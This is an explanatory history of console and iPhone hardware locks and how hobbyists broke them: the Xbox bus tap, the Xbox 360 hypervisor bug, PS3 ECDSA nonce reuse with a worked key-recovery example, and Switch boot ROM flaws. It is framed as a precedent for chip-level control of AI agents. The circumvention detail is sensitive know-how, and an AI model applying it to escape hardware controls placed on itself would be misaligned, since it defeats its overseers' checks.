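# How long console and smartphone locks have held against their owners, and what this says about chip-level control of AI agents

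## What is a hardware lock, and what counts as breaking it?

A hardware lock is a restriction anchored in a device's chip that stops the owner from running software the maker has not approved. Game consoles and iPhones both have one. Hobbyists have tried to open these locks for more than two decades to run homebrew (hobbyist software the maker has not approved), to turn a console into a cheap Linux computer, and very often to play games without paying for them. A jailbreak is a method an owner uses to remove or bypass such a lock. The term came into use with the iPhone, but it applies equally to consoles.

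A chip maker could build a comparable restriction, or a channel for outside commands, into the processors that run AI agents, which are AI systems that use software and services to carry out tasks for a person. It is hard to judge in the abstract whether individuals could free their own agents from such a control, and consoles and phones are the closest precedent. But how long a lock has held depends heavily on what counts as breaking it. The PlayStation 4's held for under two years by one definition and more than twelve by another.

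### Why makers lock out a paying customer

The Atari 2600, released in 1977, had no lock. In *Breaking the console*, a 2026 history of console security, Prado recounts how engineers left Atari to found Activision and sell their own games for the machine. Atari could sue, but it had no technical means to stop them. Nintendo was wary after a glut of poor games helped crash the North American market in 1983, so it built a lockout chip into its 1985 NES console and a matching chip into every licensed cartridge. Locks were therefore first meant to control who could publish games. Copying became the larger worry in the 1990s, when games moved to CDs and consumers could buy disc burners.

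Copying hurts console makers more than most companies because they sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn the money back on games. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* explains this pricing in its report of a talk by Tony Chen, an engineer who worked on Xbox security from 2011, according to Microsoft's profile page *Tony Chen*. A maker loses money on an owner who plays only copied games. Console makers also worry about cheating, because a player who can alter the software can gain an unfair advantage online over other customers.

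Phone companies have additional reasons to lock their devices. In most countries the App Store is the only ordinary way to get software onto an iPhone, and Apple takes a commission on much of what it sells there. Network operators that subsidised handsets wanted to keep them on their own networks. The lock also benefits the owner, since Apple designed its start-up checks to protect the lowest levels of software against tampering, which a thief or spy might attempt. The same checks serve both Apple's commercial interests and the owner's security, and they block an owner who wants a different operating system just as they block a thief.

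Keeping out a device's owner is much harder than keeping out an outsider. PC security normally assumes that the owner is trusted and the attacker is someone else, but on a console, as 3mdeb puts it, the owner is the threat. Owners can open the case, attach instruments to any wire, and retry as often as they like, over years, with nobody watching. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, notes that physical access can defeat software access controls. Chen's team at Microsoft therefore trusted nothing outside the main processor. In the abstract of his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), Chen warns that even data read back from the console's own working memory may be false.

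According to 3mdeb, Microsoft aimed only to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. This is a sensible target for attacks that need new parts and soldering in each console. It works less well for attacks made purely of software, because one enthusiast may spend a thousand hours developing an attack for fun, and everyone else can then copy it for free.

### One start-up, step by step

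The lock uses digital signatures. The maker keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a signature for each piece of software it approves. The device stores a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If anyone changes the software, its signature no longer matches. Reading the public key out of the chip doesn't let an owner sign other software, so the owner has to steal the private key, replace the public key, or get the device to run code without a proper check.

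Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how a phone starts. When the owner presses the power button, the processor first runs the boot ROM, or SecureROM, which is code fixed in the silicon at the factory. The boot ROM holds Apple's public key and uses it to check the signature on the loader, a program called iBoot. If the signature is good, the loader runs and checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, devices and all other programs. The kernel then controls which applications may run. Engineers call this sequence, in which each stage checks the maker's signature on the next, a chain of trust. If a check fails, the phone enters a recovery mode and waits for a computer to restore it over USB.

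Some consoles add a hypervisor, a layer beneath the kernel that limits what the kernel can do. The order is otherwise much the same, and what an owner gains from a flaw depends on where in the order the flaw is.

A flaw in the boot ROM gives an owner the most control, because every later check depends on the boot ROM. The Nintendo Switch is the standard example, and MITRE, an American research organisation, uses it in *TID-220*, its threat catalogue entry on "Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust". In 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in the recovery mode of the Switch's boot ROM that let an owner run any code before the protections came on. Temkin wrote in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that it compromised the processor's entire root of trust, including secrets burned into the chip. The hacking group fail0verflow, which also found the flaw, wrote in *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*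 that every Switch then in existence would stay vulnerable for good. Such a flaw is called unpatchable because no software update can remove it from units already sold.

Makers accept that risk because if they could rewrite the boot ROM after sale, so could anyone with a strong enough exploit (a technique that turns a flaw into control), as Temkin pointed out in Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles*. The maker can still change units it has yet to build. Nintendo and its chip supplier Nvidia corrected new Switches by setting fuses in the factory, according to HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks*. A later hardware revision (a production run with changed chips or circuits) can also correct the flaw.

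Even a boot ROM break has limits. The owner normally has to repeat it at every start, because the altered software would otherwise fail the ordinary check. It may also not defeat separate security chips. According to CERT/CC, checkm8, a boot ROM exploit for older iPhones, did not open data protected by Apple's Secure Enclave unless the attacker also had the PIN or fingerprint. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) reported another boot ROM exploit as recently as June 2026. It requires physical access to the phone and a small circuit board connected to its USB port.

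The signature check can fail even when its code is correct. In fault injection, or glitching, an attacker disturbs the chip's power, clock or reset signal to make the chip skip or garble an instruction, ideally the one that compares two values and rejects the software. An update can sometimes make the glitch harder to time, but the weakness is in the circuit, and Prado notes that Microsoft had to change the Xbox 360's hardware to deal with one such attack. Glitching belongs with boot ROM flaws when measuring how long a lock lasted.

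The loader sits in storage that the maker can rewrite. An owner who controls the loader can start any kernel, which is nearly as good as controlling the boot ROM, but the maker can replace the faulty loader in the next update. That repair holds only if the device also has rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older, vulnerable version.

Most of the public history of PlayStation 4 hacking concerns the kernel. An owner with kernel-level control can switch off the test that rejects unapproved applications, and running homebrew and copied games then mostly requires writing the tools. When the developer SpecterDev published a PS4 kernel exploit in December 2017, he said that it contained nothing to defeat anti-piracy measures or run homebrew (The Hacker News, 2017). Another developer released a homebrew enabler about three weeks later, going by the dates in ConsoleMods'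 *PS4:Scene History*, a chronology that enthusiasts maintain. Once the maker patches a kernel flaw, it survives only on devices whose owners decline the update. On devices with a hypervisor beneath the kernel, controlling the kernel also doesn't give full control of the machine.

Finally, a userland exploit gives control of one ordinary application but not of the kernel, so the owner can do roughly what that application could already do. On the PS4 it was usually a first step. Synacktiv's *This is for the Pwners* describes the typical attack as one on the web browser followed by one on the kernel. An update can usually fix the application, but PSDevWiki's *Vulnerabilities*, a hobbyist catalogue, lists a flaw in how the game *Okage Shadow King* reads saved files as unpatchable in theory. Sony approved and sold the game with a valid signature.

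Whether a maker can repair a flaw therefore depends on what it can still replace. The abstract for RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes a console designed so that every layer above the boot ROM could be replaced.

### Four clocks

There are at least four ways to measure how long any device's lock lasted, all counting from the day the device first went on sale.

1. The any-code clock stops when someone first runs unauthorised code of any kind, even inside a single program.
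2. The kernel clock stops at the first public method that gives kernel-level control on some software version, however old.
3. The current-product clock stops at the first public method that gives such control on the units and software then being sold.
4. The boot ROM clock stops at the first public break of the boot ROM or its equivalent.

A method is public if an owner with a suitable device can obtain and use it, so a demonstration on stage does not count. One break can stop several clocks. The Switch flaw stopped all that were still running, because it worked on every unit then on sale, whatever software it ran.

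For the current-product clock, "software then being sold" means the newest public release, which a new owner will usually have after the first evening online. Unsold devices may hold older software. HotHardware reported that Switches with the corrected chip were still arriving with version 4.0.1, which had a kernel-level weakness that Nintendo had largely fixed in 5.0.0. Old stock is a real loophole, though it shrinks over time.

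### The PlayStation 4: broken or not?

In the abstract for his October 2019 presentation on Xbox security, Chen wrote that the Xbox One and the PS4 had been on the market for close to six years "without hackers being able to crack the system to enable piracy or cheating". He called this a first in the history of consoles.

Yet by then anyone could download kernel exploits for the PS4. The table combines the affected versions from PSDevWiki with the publication dates from ConsoleMods. Times run from the American launch on 15 November 2013.

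| Newest PS4 version affected | Version with the fix | Exploit code public | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76 | 2.00 (October 2014) | March 2016 | 2 years 4 months |
| 4.05 | 4.06 | December 2017 | 4 years 1 month |
| 4.55 | 4.70 | February 2018 | 4 years 3 months |
| 5.07 | 5.50 (March 2018) | May 2018 | 4 years 6 months |

Volunteers compiled both lists, but better sources support the entries that matter here. fail0verflow, the group that first described the 4.05 flaw in detail, confirms in *The First PS4 Kernel Exploit* that Sony had fixed it in 4.06. Gematsu's *PS4 system software update version 5.50 now available* (2018) dates 5.50 to March 2018, and Rox's *PlayStation 4 firmware 5.05 jailbreak released* (2018) dates the last exploit in the table to the week before 1 June. *This Is For The Pwners*, a set of slides by security researcher Meffre (2020), gives the same upper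 limit of 5.07.

These exploits were connected to piracy, so the abstract can't be defended on the grounds that they weren't. Rox lists *God of War* and *Horizon: Zero Dawn* among the games that the May 2018 release would let owners run, and KitGuru reported that the release's developers had held it back to limit immediate piracy of Sony's big exclusives.

The "Fixed" column does support the abstract, because it shows that Sony repaired all four flaws before the code became public, about 17 months before in the first case and less than three in the last. When Chen spoke, the PS4 had been on version 6.72 or later since July, as GamingBolt's *PS4’s Newest Firmware Update Is Live Now* (2019) shows, and no public kernel exploit worked on any version after 5.07. Someone who bought a console that autumn and updated it had no jailbreak available, but someone who had left an old one on 5.05 had had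 one for sixteen months. The abstract is therefore right by the current-product clock but wrong by the kernel clock, which had stopped in March 2016.

The other two clocks are even further apart. Unauthorised code was running on the PS4 by 2 September 2015, when a developer known as CTurt released a Game Boy emulator for it. Such code probably first ran in October 2014. ConsoleMods dates the browser exploit that made this possible to October 2015, but that would put the exploit after the emulator. In August 2016 a browser exploit worked on 3.55, the newest version at the time, but it gave control of only the browser, so it does not stop the current-product clock.

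Prado finds no widely documented public break of the PS4's boot ROM, its hardware root of trust, as of 2026. PSDevWiki describes a borderline case, in which attacks recover keys from the PS4's southbridge, a companion chip that handles storage and other devices, and from there reach the main kernel. These attacks don't count as a break on the boot ROM clock because the first code on the main processor stays intact, though an owner able to carry them out might reasonably disagree.

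All of these dates also depend on when people chose to publish. CTurt had kernel control on 6 December 2015 but withheld the full code. In *Hacking the PS4, part 3* (2015), he complains of strangers pleading for a jailbreak so that they could pirate games. Andy Nguyen found a kernel flaw in June 2019, before Chen's talk, and reported it to Sony for a $10,000 reward. He made it public only in July 2020, after the fix, according to Security Report's *PlayStation discloses “severe” Use-After-Free kernel vulnerability*. According to PSDevWiki, another hacker had known of the same flaw since August 2018 and kept it to himself.

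Ordinary owners can use only methods that someone has released, so the last three clocks are based on public methods. These clocks overstate how long the lock resisted the most skilled attackers. For example, the Chinese security firm Chaitin showed Linux running on PS4 version 4.01 in October 2016, six weeks after Sony released 4.00, but owners waited another fourteen months for a public exploit of the same flaw.

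## How quickly were the consoles of 2000 to 2012 opened, and why?

In December 2007 Michael Steil, a programmer who had worked on hacking the original Xbox, showed a table of how long the locks on a dozen devices had lasted. He was speaking at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hackers' conference in Germany. The table was a small part of Steil and Domke's *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard* (2007), a talk about how Felix Domke had broken into the Xbox 360. Steil updated it in a blog post, *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010), under the slogan "Linux is inevitable", by which he meant that if a maker locks down a popular device, someone will eventually run their own code on it.

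| Device | Year | Protections | Time to first hack | Motives and side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | Not given | Not given | Piracy |
| dbox2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | Signed kernel | 3 months | Linux, pay-TV decoding |
| GameCube | 2001 | Encrypted start-up | 12 months | Homebrew, piracy |
| Xbox | 2001 | Encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew, piracy |
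| iPod | 2001 | Checksum | Under 12 months | Linux |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | Signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | Homebrew, piracy |
| PSP | 2004 | Signed start-up and programs | 2 months | Homebrew, piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | Encrypted and signed start-up and programs, encrypted memory, hypervisor, fuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew, leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Encrypted and signed start-up and programs, hypervisor, fuses, isolated processor core | 4 years ("not yet" in 2007) | Piracy, homebrew |
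| Wii | 2006 | Encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux, piracy |
| Apple TV | 2007 | Signed loader | 2 weeks | Linux, piracy |
| iPhone | 2007 | Signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 11 days ("1 month" in 2007) | Homebrew, unlocking from networks, piracy |
| iPad | 2010 | Signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 1 day | Homebrew, piracy |

Steil concluded that better protection takes longer to break, with two exceptions. The GameCube had weak protection but lasted a year, because the people who might have hacked it were busy with the Xbox. The PlayStation 3 lasted about four years because Sony let buyers install Linux on it, which left hackers with little reason to attack. He also held that nobody in the 2007 table had hacked a device in order to run copied games and that piracy was only a side effect, although his row for the PlayStation 2 lists piracy as the motive. If he is right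 about motives, a console maker could protect its games by letting hobbyists run their own software.

### What the table counts

Steil cites no source for any of the times. He and Domke took part in several of the hacks, so they presumably knew some dates firsthand, but they also campaigned for open consoles. They led Free60, a project to run Linux and homebrew on the Xbox 360, and urged console makers to open their machines as Sony had (Domke and Steil 2009).

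Other accounts repeat the figures without independently confirming them. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* also reports that the Wii was opened in a month and the Xbox 360 in about a year. But the article was covering a talk by fail0verflow, whose slides, *Console Hacking 2010* by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), reproduce Steil's table.

Steil's figure of one month for the Wii is particularly hard to match to an event. At the end of the December 2007 talk, thirteen months after the console went on sale, bushing, one of its hackers, explained how they had broken into it. Steil may have counted some narrower achievement. The Wii break was serious, since bushing and colleagues put the number of consoles with a vulnerable boot loader at 30 million out of 73 million. Steil is the only source for the PSP's two months, and he doesn't say whether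 he counted from the Japanese launch in December 2004 or the American launch the following March.

Readers raised better objections in the comments under Steil's post. One complained that the table compared unlike hacks. On the original Xbox, hackers had broken the whole chain of trust from the start-up code onwards, while on the Xbox 360 they had found a kernel-level flaw that Microsoft could repair. Another asked why Domke's control of the Xbox 360's hypervisor counted as a hack when George Hotz's access to the PlayStation 3's hypervisor in January 2010 did not. Steil did not count Hotz's work because it had not led to a working hack of the security system. That is a fair test, but he would need to apply it to every row of the table.

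Several readers pointed to the Xbox 360's disc drive, whose software hackers altered in 2006 so that it passed copied discs off as originals. This made piracy possible, because the copied games still carried Microsoft's signatures, but it didn't let anyone run their own code. Domke replied that Steil had ignored the drive hack because it was a separate matter. That is correct for an owner who wanted homebrew, but Microsoft had built the lock largely to stop copying, so for Microsoft part of it had already failed.

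The argument about motive became heated. A commenter called John said that teams selling $150 modchips (add-on chips that defeat a lock) could hardly expect to profit from homebrew. He claimed to have written one hack himself for piracy, adding anti-piracy features only to protect himself. Domke asked for an example of a hack in the table that had substantial funding. He argued that companies usually move in after hobbyists have done the hard part, because nobody invests in a search that may find nothing. He conceded that the PlayStation 2 and the commercial PlayStation 3 device of 2010 were probably exceptions. Nobody in the exchange produced documents, so the evidence about motives is testimony from people with reputations to protect.

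The link between how well a console was protected and how long it took to open is also weaker than Steil suggests. The table gives times for seven consoles, and he sets two of them aside. Sources disagree about how well the others were protected. Steil credits the Wii only with encrypted start-up, whereas bushing and colleagues list a boot ROM inside the chip and public-key cryptography for the Wii, both Xboxes and the PlayStation 3.

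"Inevitable" also sets no deadline, so a lock that fails after its product is no longer sold still counts as a defeat in Steil's terms, though its maker may be quite content. The individual breaks are more informative because each shows what kind of mistake made it possible.

### The original Xbox: a secret on a readable wire

The Xbox resembled a cheap, versatile PC, and RET2's *jtag hacking the original xbox 2023* (2023) describes how technical hobbyists immediately looked for ways to run homebrew and other operating systems on it. Microsoft had built it mostly from existing parts. According to *xbox 360*, an account of its successor's design, neither Intel nor Nvidia would share its chip designs with Microsoft early in the project, so the security system had to sit outside their two critical chips.

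Microsoft hid 512 bytes of start-up code in a companion chip, the southbridge. The code contained a secret key for decrypting the loader. Each time the console started, the main processor fetched this code unencrypted across wires on the circuit board. The designers relied on the data moving too fast for anyone to read.

*Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) describes how Andrew Huang, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, read the Xbox's hidden start-up code. The console's ordinary flash memory held what appeared to be that code, but the code there decrypted nothing. When Huang overwrote the place in flash where the processor should have begun, the Xbox still started normally, so the real code had to be elsewhere. Opening the chip that held it would have required an electron microscope. Tapping the main memory would have meant probing at least 128 data pins, with four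 adapters at about $600 each. Huang instead tapped the link to the southbridge, which had only ten distinct signals. They ran in parallel lines, and some had labels printed beside them on the board.

A commercial analyser for that link cost more than $25,000. Huang built his own tap in three weeks of spare time for about $50 a board, and connected it to a programmable chip he already had from his thesis work. He found the key in the captured data.

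The key mattered so much because Microsoft had protected the loader with a symmetric cipher rather than a digital signature. In such a cipher the same key encrypts and decrypts, so anyone who could read the key could also prepare a loader that the console would accept. Every Xbox held the same key, so reading it from one console was enough for all of them. The only other check was for a fixed 32-bit value near the end of the decrypted loader, which Huang could also supply. He recommended using signatures, but doubted that the code to check them would fit in 512 bytes.

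In an addendum, Huang describes another way in besides the exposed wire, discovered by someone known as visor. Before checking anything, the start-up code carried out a list of hardware settings from the unprotected flash memory, and an altered list could make it skip the check without a key. Huang dated his memo 26 May 2002, six months after the American launch. Steil's figure of four months points to March, but he doesn't say what happened then.

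### The Xbox 360: half a number

Microsoft learned from this and put the Xbox 360's boot ROM inside the main processor. The console also encrypted program code in working memory with a key that changed at every start, so tapping the wires would have gained an attacker little. Games ran with limited rights. Only a small hypervisor had full control of the machine, and it allowed only code that was encrypted and protected from changes to run.

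Programs on the Xbox 360 called the hypervisor's services by number. There were 97 services, numbered 0 to 96, and the hypervisor was supposed to reject any higher number. *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) revealed that the hypervisor checked only the lower 32 bits of the 64-bit number, but then used all 64 bits to find the service in memory.

The mistake is like that of a clerk who must turn away any ticket numbered 97 or above but reads only the last four digits. The clerk accepts ticket 50,000,046 as number 46, then walks to shelf 50,000,046. On the Xbox 360, the unread half of the number could direct the hypervisor to memory accessed without encryption or tamper checks, where an attacker could prepare what it would find. The attacker then controlled the whole machine. Owners usually reached the flaw through the game *King Kong*, which loaded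 unsigned graphics code, so they needed the disc at every start.

The dates in the advisory show that Steil's 12 months mostly reflects when Microsoft introduced the flaw. The Xbox 360 went on sale in America on 22 November 2005 with a hypervisor that didn't contain it. Microsoft added it in an update on 31 October 2006, and by 16 November the hackers were running their own code, 16 days after the update and just under a year after launch. The 12 months also refers to a private success. The hackers demonstrated their work on 30 December, Microsoft released a fix on 9 January 2007, and the full details appeared only on 28 February. By the kernel clock, which runs until a method is public, the lock had held for a year and three months.

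icode4.coffee, a console hacker's site, calls this the hypervisor's only known exploit up to the one that the site's author later developed. He had searched for years without finding anything significant and, according to icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, came back to the problem after seven years as a professional security engineer.

Because software flaws were so rare, hackers looked for ways to bring the old one back. To prevent a return to older software, updates permanently burned fuses, which are tiny links in the chip. *Modern Game Console Exploitation* (DeBusschere and McCambridge, 2012) describes a way around this protection from some time after summer 2007. The console took measurably longer to reject a check value whose first part was correct, so an attacker could work out the right value piece by piece and reinstall vulnerable software. This worked on consoles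 with up-to-date software until Microsoft fixed how the console compared the values, so up-to-date consoles seem to have held for about two years.

In 2009 hackers found a more convenient route. Free60's *The JTAG / SMC Hack* explains that the consoles still had a start-up mode left over from the factory, and that a change Microsoft made to this mode let it start the vulnerable 2006 software regardless of how many fuses had been burned. Soldered connections then triggered the old flaw, so hackers no longer needed the *King Kong* disc. Microsoft released a fix before the hack came out. On 11 August 2009 Domke and Steil reported that an update had overwritten the first loader that Microsoft could change, and they advised owners not to install it. The new method worked only on consoles without the update.

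The 2011 method was a form of glitching and didn't depend on an old flaw. A hacker called GliGli slowed the processor and sent it a reset pulse, too short to restart it, while it was comparing the next loader's check value with the correct one. Each attempt worked about 25% of the time, according to Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, so the console retried until it started. On the redesigned slim model, the code under attack didn't check the fuses that revoke old loaders, so GliGli called the method unpatchable. He also wrote that he wanted to do as he liked with hardware he had bought, and that he had not done the work to promote piracy.

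The method was laborious because an owner had to open the console and solder in a programmable chip. A later variant could take several minutes to start the console, and PT SWARM's *Xbox 360 security in details* describes it as the only way to modify an Xbox 360 for almost six years.

### The PlayStation 3: a random number used twice

Sony sold the PlayStation 3 from November 2006 with a feature called OtherOS, which let any buyer install Linux. It also sponsored a version of Linux for the console. Linux ran on top of the hypervisor, which blocked access to some of the hardware, notably the 3D graphics. In September 2009, Sony released a slimmer model without OtherOS.

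George Hotz, already known for his iPhone hacks, published an attack in January 2010 that started from inside OtherOS. His Linux program requested access to many areas of memory from the hypervisor and then released them. Hotz disturbed the memory's electrical signals while the hypervisor was cancelling the access, so some of the cancellations failed. His program could then reach memory that the hypervisor later used for itself. This exposed the hypervisor but didn't give owners a jailbreak. In April Sony removed OtherOS from the older consoles too, through an update that owners had to install to keep using online features.

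In August 2010 the Australian firm OzMods announced PSJailbreak, the first practical jailbreak for the PlayStation 3. It was a USB device that initially cost $100 to $130, according to DeBusschere and McCambridge. It imitated a set of USB accessories that gave inconsistent descriptions of themselves, which caused the kernel to write past the end of the memory it had set aside for them. The hypervisor stayed intact, but Bushing and colleagues found that it never checked whether anyone had altered the kernel, and that it let unsigned code run. An owner with control of the kernel could therefore play copied games from the hard disk.

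On 29 December 2010 fail0verflow presented a much deeper break. Sony had encrypted its software so that outsiders couldn't study it, and only an isolated processor core could decrypt it. But the core would decrypt anything for the kernel, even if a hacker controlled the kernel. The group then found that some of the loaders copied a list of withdrawn software into memory without checking its length, and used this flaw to extract the loaders' decryption keys. They also needed Sony's private key to sign their own software, and they calculated it from the signatures on programs Sony had published.

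Sony used a standard scheme called ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. The signer has a private key *d*. To sign a program, the signer first reduces it to a number *z*, its hash, and picks a fresh random number *k*. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. The first, *r*, comes from multiplying a public point on an elliptic curve by *k* and taking the horizontal coordinate of the result. There is no practical way to work back from *r* to *k*. The second is

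s = (z + r·d) / k

All of this arithmetic is modulo a public prime number *n*, so only the remainder after dividing by *n* counts. Dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse, the number that multiplies with it to give 1.

With a single signature an outsider has one equation and two unknowns, *k* and *d*, and is stuck. Now suppose the signer uses the same *k* for two programs with hashes z1 and z2. Because *r* depends only on *k*, it is the same in both signatures, and anyone who compares them can see the repetition. The two equations are

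s1 = (z1 + r·d) / k and s2 = (z2 + r·d) / k

Subtracting one from the other removes the term that contains the private key:

s1 − s2 = (z1 − z2) / k

Everything here except *k* is public, so

k = (z1 − z2) / (s1 − s2)

and putting this value back into the equation for s1 gives the private key:

d = (s1·k − z1) / r

In a small example of the calculation, n = 23 and two signatures share r = 9. One program has z1 = 10 and s1 = 10, and the other has z2 = 3 and s2 = 4.

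- The differences are z1 − z2 = 7 and s1 − s2 = 6. The inverse of 6 is 4, because 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves remainder 1. So k = 7 × 4 = 28, which leaves 5.
- Next, s1·k − z1 = 10 × 5 − 10 = 40, which leaves 17. The inverse of 9 is 18, because 9 × 18 = 162 = 7 × 23 + 1. So d = 17 × 18 = 306, which leaves 7.

The private key is 7. To sign a new program with hash 1, a hobbyist can now compute s = (1 + 9 × 7) / 5, which comes to 22. A console that trusts this key will accept the signature (9, 22) as the maker's own. Real keys are dozens of digits long, but the steps are the same and a computer does them instantly.

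Sony had used the same *k* for every signature. Drawing a new random number each time is easy, and fail0verflow's own signing program for Wii homebrew did it in a few lines of code. GamesIndustry.biz judged the damage almost impossible to repair, because a console that rejected the old key would also reject the games people had already bought.

### Did permission to run Linux protect the PlayStation 3?

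Steil argues that if Sony had kept OtherOS, the PlayStation 3 would have been the first system that nobody ever hacked. The timing gives him some support. For almost three years Sony allowed Linux on every console, and nobody published a serious break. Then Sony withdrew it, and three breaks followed within 16 months of the slim model's release. In their slides, bushing and colleagues replace Steil's "4 years" for the PlayStation 3 with "12 months", counted from when Sony closed the system, which matches Steil's figure for the Xbox 360.

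Hotz published his hack three months before Sony removed OtherOS from existing owners' consoles, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Deep Insecurity* points out that his work prompted the removal. The programme note for the *Console Hacking 2010* talk (bushing, marcan and sven, 2010) instead places the first hacks soon after Sony removed OtherOS. Only the slim model, which Sony had already released without OtherOS, can have provoked Hotz. Steil says it did, while several commenters insist that Hotz simply wanted to be first. Hotz also used OtherOS to break in, so permission to run Linux gave hackers a better position from which to attack the console, even though it gave them less reason to do so.

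PSJailbreak fits the theory less well, because it let owners play copied games but did not itself restore Linux. Steil suggests that the removal of OtherOS might have been one of the motives, and that Hotz's attempts may have helped by providing an entry point. But the firm selling this piracy device for $100 or more had an obvious financial motive, and a free copy of Linux would not have satisfied its customers.

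Perhaps the PlayStation 3 was simply harder to break. It was certainly hard to begin on, because nobody could read its encrypted software without breaking something first. Once hackers were inside, they found little to stop them. The Xbox 360's hypervisor had one known flaw, in an update, whereas the PlayStation 3's hypervisor failed to protect the kernel at all and its maker mishandled the signing key. It would be odd if the weaker design had lasted longer on its merits. But whether it did last longer depends on the clock:

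| What hackers had achieved | Xbox 360, time since launch | PlayStation 3, time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the hypervisor | Just under 12 months (November 2006) | 3 years 2 months (January 2010) |
| A jailbreak that owners could use | 1 year 3 months at the earliest (2007) | 3 years 9 months (August 2010) |
| A break that updates could not fully repair | Over 5 years (2011) | 4 years 1 month (December 2010) |

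Microsoft never allowed Linux on the Xbox 360, yet hackers took longer to break its security beyond repair than they did with the PlayStation 3. But Steil uses OtherOS to explain the long wait for the PlayStation 3's first break, which a lack of interested attackers would delay.

Skilled attackers may have been scarce on the PlayStation 3 for reasons unrelated to Linux, though. Steil says the GameCube took a year to open because its potential hackers were busy with the Xbox, and the same could be true here. Domke and Steil were lecturing on the Xbox 360 five weeks after its launch (*Xbox and Xbox 360 Hacking*, 2005) and were still working on that console in 2009. Members of fail0verflow had spent about three years on the Wii. In GamesIndustry.biz's view, modchip makers were trying to break the PlayStation 3 all along but weren't good enough, while the few people who were good enough mostly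 stayed away until Sony annoyed them. The time the PlayStation 3 took to open can't show whether skilled hackers were content with Linux or busy with other consoles.

Price also makes the cause harder to identify. The PlayStation 3 cost $499 or $599 at its American launch, which made it expensive to experiment on. The slim model cut the price to $299 at the same time as the console lost Linux, so a rise in hacking afterwards could be due to either change. Popularity explains less, since Sony had sold over 35 million PlayStation 3s by the end of 2010, not far behind the Xbox 360's 40 million.

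The PlayStation 2 provides only limited evidence here. Sony sold a Linux kit for that console too, and Steil records that people hacked the console for piracy, but he gives no date. Huang was already mentioning a known attack in May 2002, so the hack may have come before most owners could buy the kit. One reader of Domke and Steil also objected that the kit gave owners only limited permission, since it needed a copy-protected disc to start and kept control of the hardware.

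The events after the removal of OtherOS support Steil's argument better than the quiet years before it. By autumn 2010, anyone who wanted copied games already had PSJailbreak or a free imitation. Yet a commenter under Steil's post, who appears to be Domke, observed that hackers were still trying to get Linux back and predicted that they would break the rest of the console's security in the process. One member of fail0verflow found a way to run Linux again, even on the slim model, and the group used it to study the machine before extracting the keys. OtherOS had probably kept these hackers away, and they did more damage than the company selling PSJailbreak. But OtherOS could not have kept that company away, so Steil's claim that the console would never have been hacked goes too far.

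## How have consoles sold since 2013 held up?

Measured by the time from launch to a published kernel exploit, consoles launched since 2013 have done little better than the PlayStation 3 and Xbox 360. Hackers published kernel exploits for the PlayStation 4, the PlayStation 5 and the Nintendo Switch within two and a half years of each launch. The makers have improved in other ways. They usually fix a kernel flaw before owners can exploit it, and the Switch is the only one of these consoles whose boot ROM ordinary owners can defeat.

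The table counts from each console's American launch to December 2026.

| Console and launch | Any unauthorised code | Public kernel control | Kernel control of units and software then on sale | Boot ROM break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One, November 2013 | 10 years 7 months at most | 10 years 7 months, apps only | Never while Microsoft made it | 12 years 4 months, 2013 model only |
| PlayStation 4, November 2013 | 11 months | 2 years 4 months | None known in 13 years | None known in 13 years |
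| Switch, March 2017 | 11 days | 1 year 1 month | 1 year 1 month | 1 year 1 month |
| Xbox Series X and S, November 2020 | 3 years 8 months at most | 3 years 8 months, apps only | None known in 6 years | None known in 6 years |
| PlayStation 5, November 2020 | Probably under 12 months | 1 year 10 months | None known in 6 years | None known in 6 years |
| Switch 2, June 2025 | 1 day | None known in 18 months | None known in 18 months | None known in 18 months |

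### The Xbox One: one trusted chip

Tony Chen's team at Microsoft trusted nothing outside the Xbox One's main processor and assumed that an attacker had connected instruments to every pin on it. According to 3mdeb, the team trusted the processor itself because nobody could alter its 28-nanometre circuits at a reasonable cost.

A small security processor controls the start-up. It runs the boot ROM, records a hash of each software stage as it starts, and enforces the fuses that block older versions. 3mdeb calls it a separate chip, but RE//verse places it inside the console's custom AMD processor, which fits better with the rule of trusting only one chip.

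Each key is available only at the stage that needs it. The most valuable one, which protects the first loader, is accessible only while the boot ROM is running. The console then shuts off access to it, and does the same with each later key in turn, so an attacker who takes over the kernel afterward can't steal them. Microsoft also designed the processor to decrypt a game and re-encrypt it with a different key before putting it in working memory, so tapping the memory wires doesn't reveal readable data.

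Microsoft also prepared for some of these defences to fail. Applications, the kernel, the hypervisor and the system firmware each have their own protection, and the keys change between versions. As RE//verse explains, breaking one version doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run the next. The console checks its read-only system files when it starts, and updates replace those files entirely. Switching the console off and on therefore returns it to a trusted state.

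The boot ROM is the only critical code Microsoft couldn't replace, so the company kept it small and reviewed it heavily. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts it at about 64 kilobytes, only 19 of them executable code.

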